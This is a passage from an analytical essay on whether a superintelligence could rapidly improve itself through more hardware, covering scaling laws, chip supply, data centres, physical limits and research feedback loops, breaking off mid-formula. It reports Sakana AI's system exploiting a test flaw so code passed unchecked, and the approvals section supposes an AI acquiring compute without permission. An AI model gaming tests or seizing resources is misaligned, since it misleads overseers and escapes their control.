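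A 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute used longer tasks. AI agents tried to break into a simulated company network, and a full break-in took 32 steps. Letting the agents use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59 per cent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. But better models made a larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8.

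Longer thinking can even make answers worse. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions with irrelevant details. For example, a question might say that someone has an apple and an orange, give the probability that the apple is a certain variety, and ask how many fruits there are. Some models made more mistakes when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the probability.

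A system can also attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 per cent. If each attempt has no chance of success, making more attempts will not help.

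Real problems vary a lot in difficulty, so the gains are smaller than this suggests. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. With a 15.9 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every bug, 30 attempts each would have fixed nearly all of them. Many of the bugs must therefore have been almost impossible for this model to fix. The researchers also had tests that showed which attempts had worked. When the system had to choose among its own answers to mathematics problems without such a check, the benefit soon levelled off.

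### Training a larger model

With enough new hardware, developers can train a new model rather than get more out of the old one. They plan this with scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted

L = E + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and a and b are constants. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

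Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so developers must divide their compute between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much text. The two used about the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. Developers with ten times the compute should therefore use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Doing so removes about 30 per cent of the error above E.

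Prediction error isn't the same as ability, so Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI, Epoch's combined benchmark score, instead. Across the models that Epoch has scored, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one. If ability is defined as e^ECI, then 6.5 is also its elasticity to training compute. Multiplying compute by ten gives

6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 points

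and doubling it gives about 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That gap is also due to better methods, but it gives an idea of how large 15 points is.

To compare more able models with more numerous ones, Cunningham and colleagues write the amount of AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is ability, K is the quantity of AI workers, and γ determines how much quantity a gain in ability is worth. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. A gain of 15 ECI points would then multiply AI labour by between e^(0.15 × 15) and e^(0.3 × 15), or roughly 9 to 90, though they do not report this result themselves.

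Both inputs are weak. The exponent combines a 2023 study of how far extra inference compute can make up for less training with a separate study of other tasks and later models. The 6.5 comes from comparing models, and those with more training compute also tend to be newer. If the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of compute from that of better methods and data, 6.5 is too high. Outsiders also have only rough estimates of the training compute for most models since 2024.

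A larger model also takes more compute to run, so with 3.2 times as many parameters, the same chips can run only about a third as many copies. It is unclear whether the range of 9 to 90 already includes this reduction, because Cunningham and colleagues describe K both as the number of AI researchers and as inference compute. If K is the number of researchers, the range does not include it, and the gain on a fixed set of chips would be only about 3 to 28 times.

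Larger training runs may also gain more from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Their extreme example is C = min(A, T) × T, where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, ability is 10,000. Doubling A alone adds nothing, and doubling T alone doubles ability, but doubling both multiplies it by four. If ability worked this way, a developer might already have better algorithms than its hardware could use, and new chips would then bring a larger gain than past scaling suggests.

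### Running out of text

A larger model trained in this way needs more text, and the supply of human writing is limited. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could easily be a third of that or three times as much. Some models released in 2025 were trained on about 36 trillion tokens. If training text grows by a factor of 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, developers would reach 300 trillion after increasing compute about 70-fold.

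Developers who run out of new text could repeat the text they have. Experiments in 2023 found that up to about four repetitions were nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit fell quickly. Developers could also use hardware to produce new data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from about 5 million games, as Open Philanthropy mentions, all played against itself. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Developers use the same approach when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but good examples of research judgement are much harder to produce.

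Researchers disagree about how serious the shortage is. Cunningham and colleagues cite one group that finds most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of the same data, in which case a shortage of text is unlikely to matter much. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress came from better data, through improved filtering and expensive collections of training tasks. Developers may be able to do the filtering only once, but AI systems might help design new tasks, and then hardware would again make up for part of the shortage.

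### Fast dogs and fast insects

A faster mind may be unable to do what a better one can. Vinge argued this with the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, though he added in passing that it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

In the 1998 debate, Alexander Chislenko raised a similar objection to relying on hardware. He argued that if computers could already model a small insect, a million times the memory and speed would produce only "a lot of very fast insects". Better minds would require better design methods, which either people would have to invent slowly or some automatic process would have to evolve.

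The objection is right about the first two uses of hardware. If a model can't do something at all, running it faster or in more copies won't help. The formula C^γ × K doesn't reflect this, because it lets enough copies make up for any lack of ability. GPT-4's ECI score is about 41 points below GPT-6 Astra's. With Cunningham and colleagues' exponents, somewhere between 470 and 220,000 copies of GPT-4 would equal one Astra. That may be reasonable for work that GPT-4 sometimes gets right, but perhaps no number of copies would be enough for problems it never solves. The formula is therefore probably useful only for comparing models of similar ability.

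The objection doesn't apply to training. Training on more data changes a network's connections as well as its speed, so it is closer to rewiring the dog. It is also the kind of automatic process that Chislenko thought might be necessary. People had to invent the training methods, but developers have since produced much better models largely by using the same general methods with far more compute. Longer thinking falls somewhere in between. It helps a model use and combine skills it already has to solve problems that it would get wrong in a quick answer.

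However, a larger brain or computer is not necessarily more intelligent. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* says a cow is no smarter than a mouse, though its brain is more than 100 times as large. It suggests that larger bodies need more neurons for routine work such as controlling muscles. Likewise, a company could fill a data centre with hardware that only stores logs and serves web pages. Scaling laws describe networks that developers train carefully, with parameters and data in suitable proportions.

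### Problems that hardware barely dents

For some problems, each added step multiplies the work. A program that checks every combination of n two-way choices has 2ⁿ combinations to check, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. A chess player has about 35 possible moves in a typical position, so a program that searches every line of play can look only about four moves further ahead with a million times the hardware, counting each player's move separately.

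Many problems in planning, scheduling and engineering have this form, but more hardware could still add to a machine's ability to deal with them. People can't solve these problems exactly either, so a superintelligence would only have to find better approximate answers than the best humans. Chess programs did this with much less than a complete search, by ignoring most of the moves and estimating how good a position is without playing it out. In many experiments, doubling the hardware has added about 60 points to a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. A 60-point lead means scoring about 58 per cent against the same program on the original hardware, and ten doublings would raise this to about 97 per cent.

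The diminishing return in Vinge's joke about Murphy's law means that each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of ability. Whether this matters depends on how useful each gain is. In chess, a small advantage is often enough to win. In weather forecasting, a small error in the initial measurements grows until the forecast is useless, and even a much larger computer may extend the useful forecast by only a few days. A superintelligence with ten times the hardware would probably gain a lot in some fields and hardly anything in others.

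### Work that is hard to split

Running more copies of a system helps most when the copies can work separately. *Superintelligence 5* gives finding a fact on the internet as an example where extra workers help little. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at normal speed would be only a little quicker than one. A long proof is similar if each step depends on the one before.

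A single fast mind can do almost everything that a group of slower ones can, by working on the parts of a task in turn. *Superintelligence 5* considers a possible exception, which is that groups benefit from people with different knowledge and approaches, but argues that one fast system could also try several approaches. Speed is therefore a more flexible use of hardware than running more minds, but it is harder to increase by adding hardware because a model's layers have to run in order.

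Most large projects contain both parallel and sequential work. A thousand copies could test a thousand possible designs in parallel, but one of them might then have to spend a week combining the results. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to people, except that sequential work limits the speedup instead of human effort. Adding copies doesn't shorten the sequential part, but a developer can shorten it with faster chips or a better model that needs fewer steps.

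### Delay in a very large mind

A signal on the fastest nerve fibres crosses a human brain in about a millisecond. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in that time. A machine that thought at human speed could therefore be as large as a city without having longer signal delays than a brain.

A faster machine would have to be smaller. If it thought a million times as fast as a person, it would need to send signals across itself in a billionth of a second, and light travels only 20 centimetres through optical fibre in that time. If its parts were on opposite sides of the Earth, a message between them would take a tenth of a second, which would seem like 28 hours to the machine, so it would be more like an organisation with distant offices than a single thinker.

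Delay affects how a system can grow, but doesn't stop it from growing. Operators can add copies anywhere in the world if the copies rarely need to communicate. Training is harder to spread out because the chips normally have to combine their results after every small adjustment to the model. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind avoided much of this communication by having separate groups of chips train independently for hundreds of steps before combining results. Their small test models performed about as well as models trained the usual way, with 500 times less communication. A very large mind might work similarly, with quick thinking inside each building and slower coordination between buildings.

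### How far chips are from physical limits

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, or more than 200 million times as much. The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because a FLOP involves many bits. If each one required a thousand erasures, the chip would still use over 200,000 times the minimum.

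By the same measure, a brain that did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts would be about 35 times as efficient as the H100. If the true figure is 10¹³, the chip is already about three times as efficient as the brain.

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. In principle, a reversible computer could avoid most erasures by keeping enough information to undo every step. But such machines would have to run slowly to save energy, and nobody has built one that is useful for AI. The ultimate limits are much further away. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated from quantum mechanics that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that rate, it would have to turn all its mass into energy for computing, and nobody knows how to build such a computer.

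The limit is much closer for the kind of chip that companies make today. In 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the energy lost in switching transistors, in the wires between them and through leakage. They concluded that such chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as those then in use, with a wide margin of error. Newer chips have already achieved some of that gain. If the slope of 6.5 held that far, a 200-fold improvement would add about 34 ECI points for the same energy. To go further, developers would need a different kind of chip, better software or more electricity.

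## How a system could get more hardware, and how long that takes

Premise 3 is that a superintelligence, or the people who run it, can get more hardware quickly. The time this takes depends on how much they want. It takes days to get more out of the chips they already have and months to rent or buy others, but new power supplies and chip factories take years. Each faster method has a limit, and enlarging the system beyond that limit requires a slower one.

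### Getting more work from the same chips

AI chips rarely reach their peak speed, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, the chips did only about 40 per cent of the calculations they could have done in theory. Programmers can reduce the waiting by rewriting kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a chip. This requires no new hardware, so a company can start using a better kernel within days.

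In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that does some of this work. Language models propose changes to a program, a computer measures how well each version runs, and the next round starts from the best versions. AlphaEvolve made one important kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

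Fifty improvements of 1 per cent each would together make training about 1.6 times as fast. But such gains can't continue for long, because no kernel can run faster than the chip. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in speed, and from Meta's 40 per cent the largest possible gain is a factor of 2.5. Algorithms that need fewer calculations have no such obvious ceiling, but they count as better software rather than better use of hardware.

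Anyone who leaves this work to an AI also needs a reliable test of the results. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI said it had built a system that made AI code run 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test, so some of its code passed without doing the full calculation. The company admitted the mistake.

### Moving chips from other uses

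A company with a million chips doesn't use them all for its best model, and managers can reassign many of the others in hours.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other preparatory work. In principle, it could have made its final runs ten times as large without new chips, but it would have had to stop nearly all of its experiments and its search for better methods.

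OpenAI has since moved a lot of computing to AI coding tools for its own staff. In July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute running these tools had grown 100-fold in six months, which is a doubling about every 27 days. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of the coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. The compute share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. If it had reached 10 per cent by July, it could double only a little more than three more times.

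Google and Meta could take chips from their other businesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's AI computing at the end of 2025. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. Either company could therefore roughly double the computing behind its best models, but it would lose some of the services that pay for the chips.

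### Renting and buying

In mid-2025, a customer could reserve up to a thousand chips from a cloud company with six hours' to three days' notice, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, which is roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Buying tens of thousands of chips took about half a year, mostly for negotiation and delivery. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three more months to install them, but by the end of the year it needed only weeks.

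A company that wants hundreds of thousands of chips immediately has to get them from someone who already has them running. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by its competitor xAI, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s and that the whole deal costs up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic was probably using the equivalent of a little over a million H100s at the end of 2025, so this one contract increased its computing power by more than a quarter without any new construction.

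But the supply of chips to rent is limited. By the same estimates, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equalled about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million. If it had rented every other working AI chip in the world, its computing would have grown about ninefold, and most of those chips were not for rent. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing, so a large customer has few companies to rent from.

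A buyer who wants more than this has to wait for new chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. If sales keep growing at this pace, the growth of the whole stock will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year, because recent chips make up most of it.

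Much of the growth comes from higher spending. After the first quarter, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These companies can still find the money, but they will soon have to borrow more of it. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that in the third quarter the combined investment of these four and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations.

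OpenAI's computing grew even faster than the world's, roughly quadrupling each year through 2025, but that can't last because it relied on a rising share of the total. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20 per cent of the world's AI computing. If their computing grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year. The industry already spends almost 1 per cent of world output, so after seven doublings it would be spending more than the world now produces.

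### Whether there is a hardware overhang

A superintelligence might not have to wait for new chips if the world already had far more hardware than it needed when someone discovered the software for it. This is called a hardware overhang. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, about three H100s could run one mind at human speed, so the 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025 could run about five million of them. Nobody has the software to do this.

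Those chips would already be in use, though. AI companies have used new chips about as fast as they could get them, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A newly discovered program would have to outbid the chips' present users. It could probably do so in many cases, since a program that did the work of an excellent engineer on three chips would earn far more than those chips earn by choosing adverts. But existing contracts and the owners' own needs would make the change take months rather than days.

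The developer of a new model usually has some spare hardware, because the chips that trained the model are free once training ends. Training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as producing one, so chips that trained a model on 36 trillion tokens in 90 days could produce up to 108 trillion tokens in the next 90. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 280,000 streams of text running day and night. The real number would be lower, since chips usually run less efficiently when they produce text than when they train. Even so, a company that had just trained its first superintelligence could run a very large number of copies almost immediately.

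More efficient software can also create an overhang, even when every chip is busy. If a company discovered a method that needed a hundredth of the computing, its existing chips would do the work of a hundred times as many. However, developers normally find improvements one at a time and use each immediately. They add chips or improve code when doing so would help, long before the system is superintelligent, so the superintelligence may have little left to gain this way.

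In 2026, a hardware overhang exists in the sense that no single model runs on more than a modest share of the world's AI chips. A superintelligence could grow several-fold by taking over chips from less valuable work, but to grow a thousandfold it would need either a sudden discovery in software or a lot of new hardware.

### Designing better chips

A better chip design gives a buyer more computing for the same money and electricity, and chip makers can often produce it in existing factories. But engineers usually need two years or more to design an advanced AI chip. A factory then takes three months or more to make the first samples, because each silicon wafer goes through about a thousand steps. The engineers test the samples and often have to fix faults and send the design back to the factory.

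AI already helps with parts of chip design. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that a program now called AlphaChip could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has since used it for several generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself. For the 2024 generation, Google said AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks, with wiring 6.2 per cent shorter than in human designers' layouts.

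Other researchers doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. A team led by Andrew Kahng tried to reproduce the results in 2023 and found that commercial software and a traditional optimisation technique often did better. Google replied that the team had skipped Google's step of training the system on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. Google's continued use of the program is some evidence that it works, but outsiders can't check the comparison on Google's own chips.

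AI has also improved smaller parts of chips. In 2022, Nvidia reported that it had used machine learning to design circuits for adding numbers that were up to 25 per cent smaller than those from standard design software at the same speed. It also said that its H100 generation contained almost 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2025 that the company's models had greatly reduced the area of parts of the chip it was designing with Broadcom. He added that human experts could have found the same improvements, although some would have taken them another month.

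AI has saved chip designers time and improved some parts of chips, but nobody has reported an AI that designed a whole leading chip by itself. Even an AI that could do this in a day would have to wait for a factory to make the chip and for tests to be completed, so a new generation would probably take most of a year. The new design also wouldn't speed up the chips already in data centres.

New chip designs make a noticeable difference once factories switch to them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more chips, and each was on average about 20 per cent more powerful. The capacity to run models can grow faster than raw computing power. By another Epoch AI measure, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, the world's capacity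 to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Data centres, electricity and chip factories

Once existing buildings are full, additional chips need new space. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing has doubled every seven months. The largest sites therefore get about 40 per cent more computing from each watt every year.

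The times below are typical and come mostly from Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates. The figures for the building shell and the grid connection come from *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026), which cites the property company JLL for the grid figure.

| What people have to build or obtain | Usual time |
|---|---|
| The shell of a data centre | 18 to 24 months |
| A connection to the US electricity grid | 4 years on average |
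| A very large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| New machines for an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | 4 to 5 years |

Companies can do much of this work at the same time, so the total time is roughly that of the slowest job, not the sum of the rows.

Determined companies have built data centers far faster than usual. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days, partly because it used an existing building and brought in gas turbines rather than waiting for the grid. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives between 1 and 3.6 years for the biggest American sites to go from the start of construction to a full gigawatt of power, though some of the dates were still projections at the time.

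The projections may have been too optimistic. Epoch AI expected the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which houses computers for OpenAI, to reach a gigawatt in July 2026. *Where are all the data centers*, from Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter very critical of the AI industry, claims that nearly two years into the project only two buildings were running, at about 103 megawatts each. That claim relies on unnamed sources, but Epoch AI's method can't settle the matter either, because satellite images show cooling equipment and not how many chips are inside. Cooling is also only a rough guide to power, and Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could be half or twice its model's estimate.

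Getting electricity is often the slowest step in the United States. A utility has to check that its lines can carry the extra load, and may have to build new ones before it connects a customer. Companies can avoid the wait by generating their own power, but so many have ordered gas turbines that by the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, had few slots left before 2029. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit American projects, though they still move faster than projects in most other countries.

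Building chip factories takes even longer. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips, and it depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine, and TSMC then needs time to install it and to reduce the number of faulty chips.

AI chips also need fast memory, stacked beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. One of them, SK Hynix of South Korea, expects memory to remain in short supply through 2030. SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this, since they will pay more and order earlier, but a shortage lasting years is plausible because memory factories also take years to build. During a shortage, extra processors without enough memory would add little to a large model.

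These delays grow with the size of the order. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year between planning and use. On the earlier trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer delays to push this back to around 2035. A year later, OpenAI's budget did not yet show the slowdown. The forecast assumed that its computing was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but Brockman has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The slower growth in worldwide chip sales fits the forecast better, but it may only be a temporary dip between generations of chips.

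### Max More's objection

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, the philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence could not change the world quickly by itself. It would need a lot of money and the cooperation of other people, firms and machines. It would also have to turn its ideas into physical things, which takes time however fast it thinks. As it became part of the economy, it would speed up the organisations around it but would mostly have to work at their pace. He expected progress to accelerate, in what he called a surge, but without the sudden break that Vinge predicted. As evidence, he said that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

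AI companies already get the money and much of the cooperation they need to add hardware. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company was reportedly going to raise its spending on computing from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next. Landlords, chip makers and even a competitor cooperated because Anthropic paid them. A superintelligence that earned more could pay more, and its owners would not need to persuade anyone that enlarging it was a good idea.

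More could answer that much of this money depends on investors' confidence. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. If investors lost confidence, growth would slow sharply even if the models kept improving. Investors also tend to wait to see what one large expansion earns before paying for the next, and that wait grows as construction takes longer.

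The money doesn't remove the physical delays either. A rich customer can get chips sooner by making others wait, but the world's output stays the same until a new factory opens. More's objection is therefore much weaker against a tenfold enlargement than against a thousandfold one, because a company could achieve a tenfold enlargement mainly by getting a larger share of existing and planned hardware.

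### Factories that build factories

The one exception More allowed was that physical change might be fast if advanced robots and nanotechnology came before superintelligence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that robots could also come afterwards, because AI would help design them, and that industry could then expand very rapidly, which they call an industrial explosion.

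Today, people have to make, operate and repair new machines, so industry can't grow much faster than its supply of skilled labour and improvements in technology allow. If AI and skilful robots could do almost all of this work, they could mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build factories and power plants. They could also make more chips for the AI that controls them. Industry could then use its added capacity to expand further, without a shortage of workers holding it back.

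In a simple example, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a group of automated factories can build an equal group in two years, since high-tech factories and power plants take roughly one to three years to build, not counting permits. If three-quarters of the factories build more factories while the rest make other goods, the total grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

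Their other estimate is based on how quickly a robot could pay for itself. If a worker earns $50,000 a year and a robot can work five times as many hours, the robot might do $250,000 worth of work a year. They put running costs at $25,000 a year and the price of a good humanoid robot at about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in less than six months. Owners who spent all the proceeds on more robots could double the number they own in that time.

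The second estimate depends on a robot that can fully replace a worker, and in 2025 the same authors compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. The value of the work would also fall once many robots were competing to do it, and the authors accept that such high returns would last only until the market was full. They expect robots to become cheaper in the meantime. If the price fell by 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number made, as it has for solar panels, a 100,000-fold increase in that total would lower the price by about 97.5 per cent.

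The first estimate may be too fast for chips, because an AI chip factory is harder to build than a car factory. If a new factory takes four and a half years instead of two, the same calculation gives a doubling about every five and a half years. AI chip sales now double much faster, every nine months, because companies have improved their chips and given AI a growing share of existing factories. Neither requires the industry to reproduce itself. Automated construction would matter most after those sources of growth had run out.

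Robots that work day and night might build a chip factory much faster than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse use fruit flies to show that faster reproduction is physically possible, but they don't claim that industry would match the flies' speed. Fruit flies have brains, muscles and digestion, yet they can double their total weight in less than a week under ideal conditions. A fly grows from food that is already close to what it is made of, whereas a chip factory needs extremely pure materials and machines from thousands of suppliers, and the slowest supplier can hold up all the others.

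Permits might slow construction too, but the authors argue that a country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry, which would press other countries to do the same. This argument is less convincing for chips in the short term, because no single country has the whole supply chain. A country that waived its permits would still have to buy from others or spend years building the whole chain itself.

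If an industrial explosion began, industry could grow a great deal. People now produce energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans would increase the supply 100-fold. But people would have to build the first capable robots and the factories for them, and even MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start. A superintelligence is therefore unlikely to get its first large increase in hardware this way.

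### Who has to agree

In nearly all of these examples, people decide to enlarge the system. A system enlarges itself only if it can make that decision and carry it out without asking anyone. Adding hardware requires several approvals, which become harder to get as the amount of hardware grows.

| Way of getting more from hardware | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|
| Faster code | Engineers who accept changes to the company's software |
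| Moving chips | Managers who divide computing between research and customers |
| Renting or buying | Budget holders for small orders, directors and investors for very large ones, and export officials for some foreign sales |
| A new chip design | Executives who pay for production, and a factory that agrees to make it |
| New data centres and factories | Local planners, environmental regulators, utilities and lenders |
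| Automated industry | Most of the same people again for every new site, as well as safety regulators |

A company can hand over the first three quite easily. If it gives an AI agent a cloud account and a monthly budget, the agent can rent more chips within that budget whenever it expects them to be useful. This would already be small-scale self-augmentation through hardware. The agent could also recommend larger purchases, and busy managers might come to approve nearly all of them, as the software company that He and colleagues studied came to leave more of its code review to AI.

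Whether the system or its owners decide to buy more hardware may hardly affect how fast it grows. Owners who expect a profit will order chips as soon as they can pay for them, and an AI's order would take just as long to arrive. But while people make the decision, they can refuse. A system could try to get computing power without permission, but this would give it access only to hardware that other people had already built. To grow beyond that, it would need people to build and supply the machines until robots could do so, and it is very hard to hide a new data centre with its own power plant from those people.

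## Whether the improvement feeds itself

Premise 4 is that gains in ability help to produce further gains. Almost everyone accepts that they help a little, but people disagree about whether they help enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the work.

### Easy gains come first

In the 1998 debate, Hanson made the classic objection that engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, so the job gets harder as they go. He wrote that Good's loop makes people picture a single engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter. If that job never got harder, each round would take less time than the last and intelligence would explode.

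His examples came from ordinary life. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and each further year of study adds less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but the improvement slows. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but the rise did not speed up. Computers made engineers far more productive for decades, but Moore's law did not speed up because chips became harder to design at the same time.

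Hanson also distinguished a jump in output from faster growth. If thinking costs half as much, the economy's output rises once, then grows at the old rate unless something makes thinking cheaper again.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later measured the growing difficulty in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chip makers had kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in research on crop yields and medicines, and in the US economy as a whole.

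This confirms Hanson's point, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistor counts. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, one round of progress would have made possible far more research than the next round needed.

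People did the research that improved chips, which is why chips didn't take off like this. Doubling the transistors on a chip gave engineers better design tools but didn't double the number of engineers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes this as the main difference between AI and earlier technologies with feedback loops. Chan, Winter and their colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI systems to do a growing share of the work on their successors, so that each advance speeds up more of the research.

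In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites the evidence about ideas and argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim whose defenders have not produced the extraordinary evidence it needs. He adds that the slowest part of a process limits its speed, that chips and energy have physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement, as in chess.

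Thorstad is right about the burden of proof for the claim that intelligence will keep accelerating until it is far beyond ours, but the claim of a shorter burst needs less evidence. His point about steady improvement is weaker than it looks, because whether improvement is steady depends on the scale used to measure it. AI models also gain a roughly constant number of ECI points each time developers double their training compute, but the loop can still accelerate if each point adds enough to the research.

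### A test for acceleration

To work out how much is enough, Cunningham and colleagues use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They hold hardware and staff fixed at first.

Growth in algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself when a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases the amount researchers add each year by more than 1 per cent. Suppose that efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 50 a year, so it grows by 50 per cent. Once efficiency reaches 101, they have to add 50.5 a year to keep growth at 50 per cent. If they add 51, growth speeds up slightly, and if they still add only 50, it slows down.

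Better algorithms affect the rate of discovery in two ways. They change how hard it is to find the next improvement, and they make the AI more able, so that it does more research. The test needs four elasticities:

- d: how much discovery changes when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and research effort stays the same;
- s: how much discovery rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent;
- m: how much research effort rises when the AI's ability rises by 1 per cent;
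- n: how much ability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

Growth accelerates if

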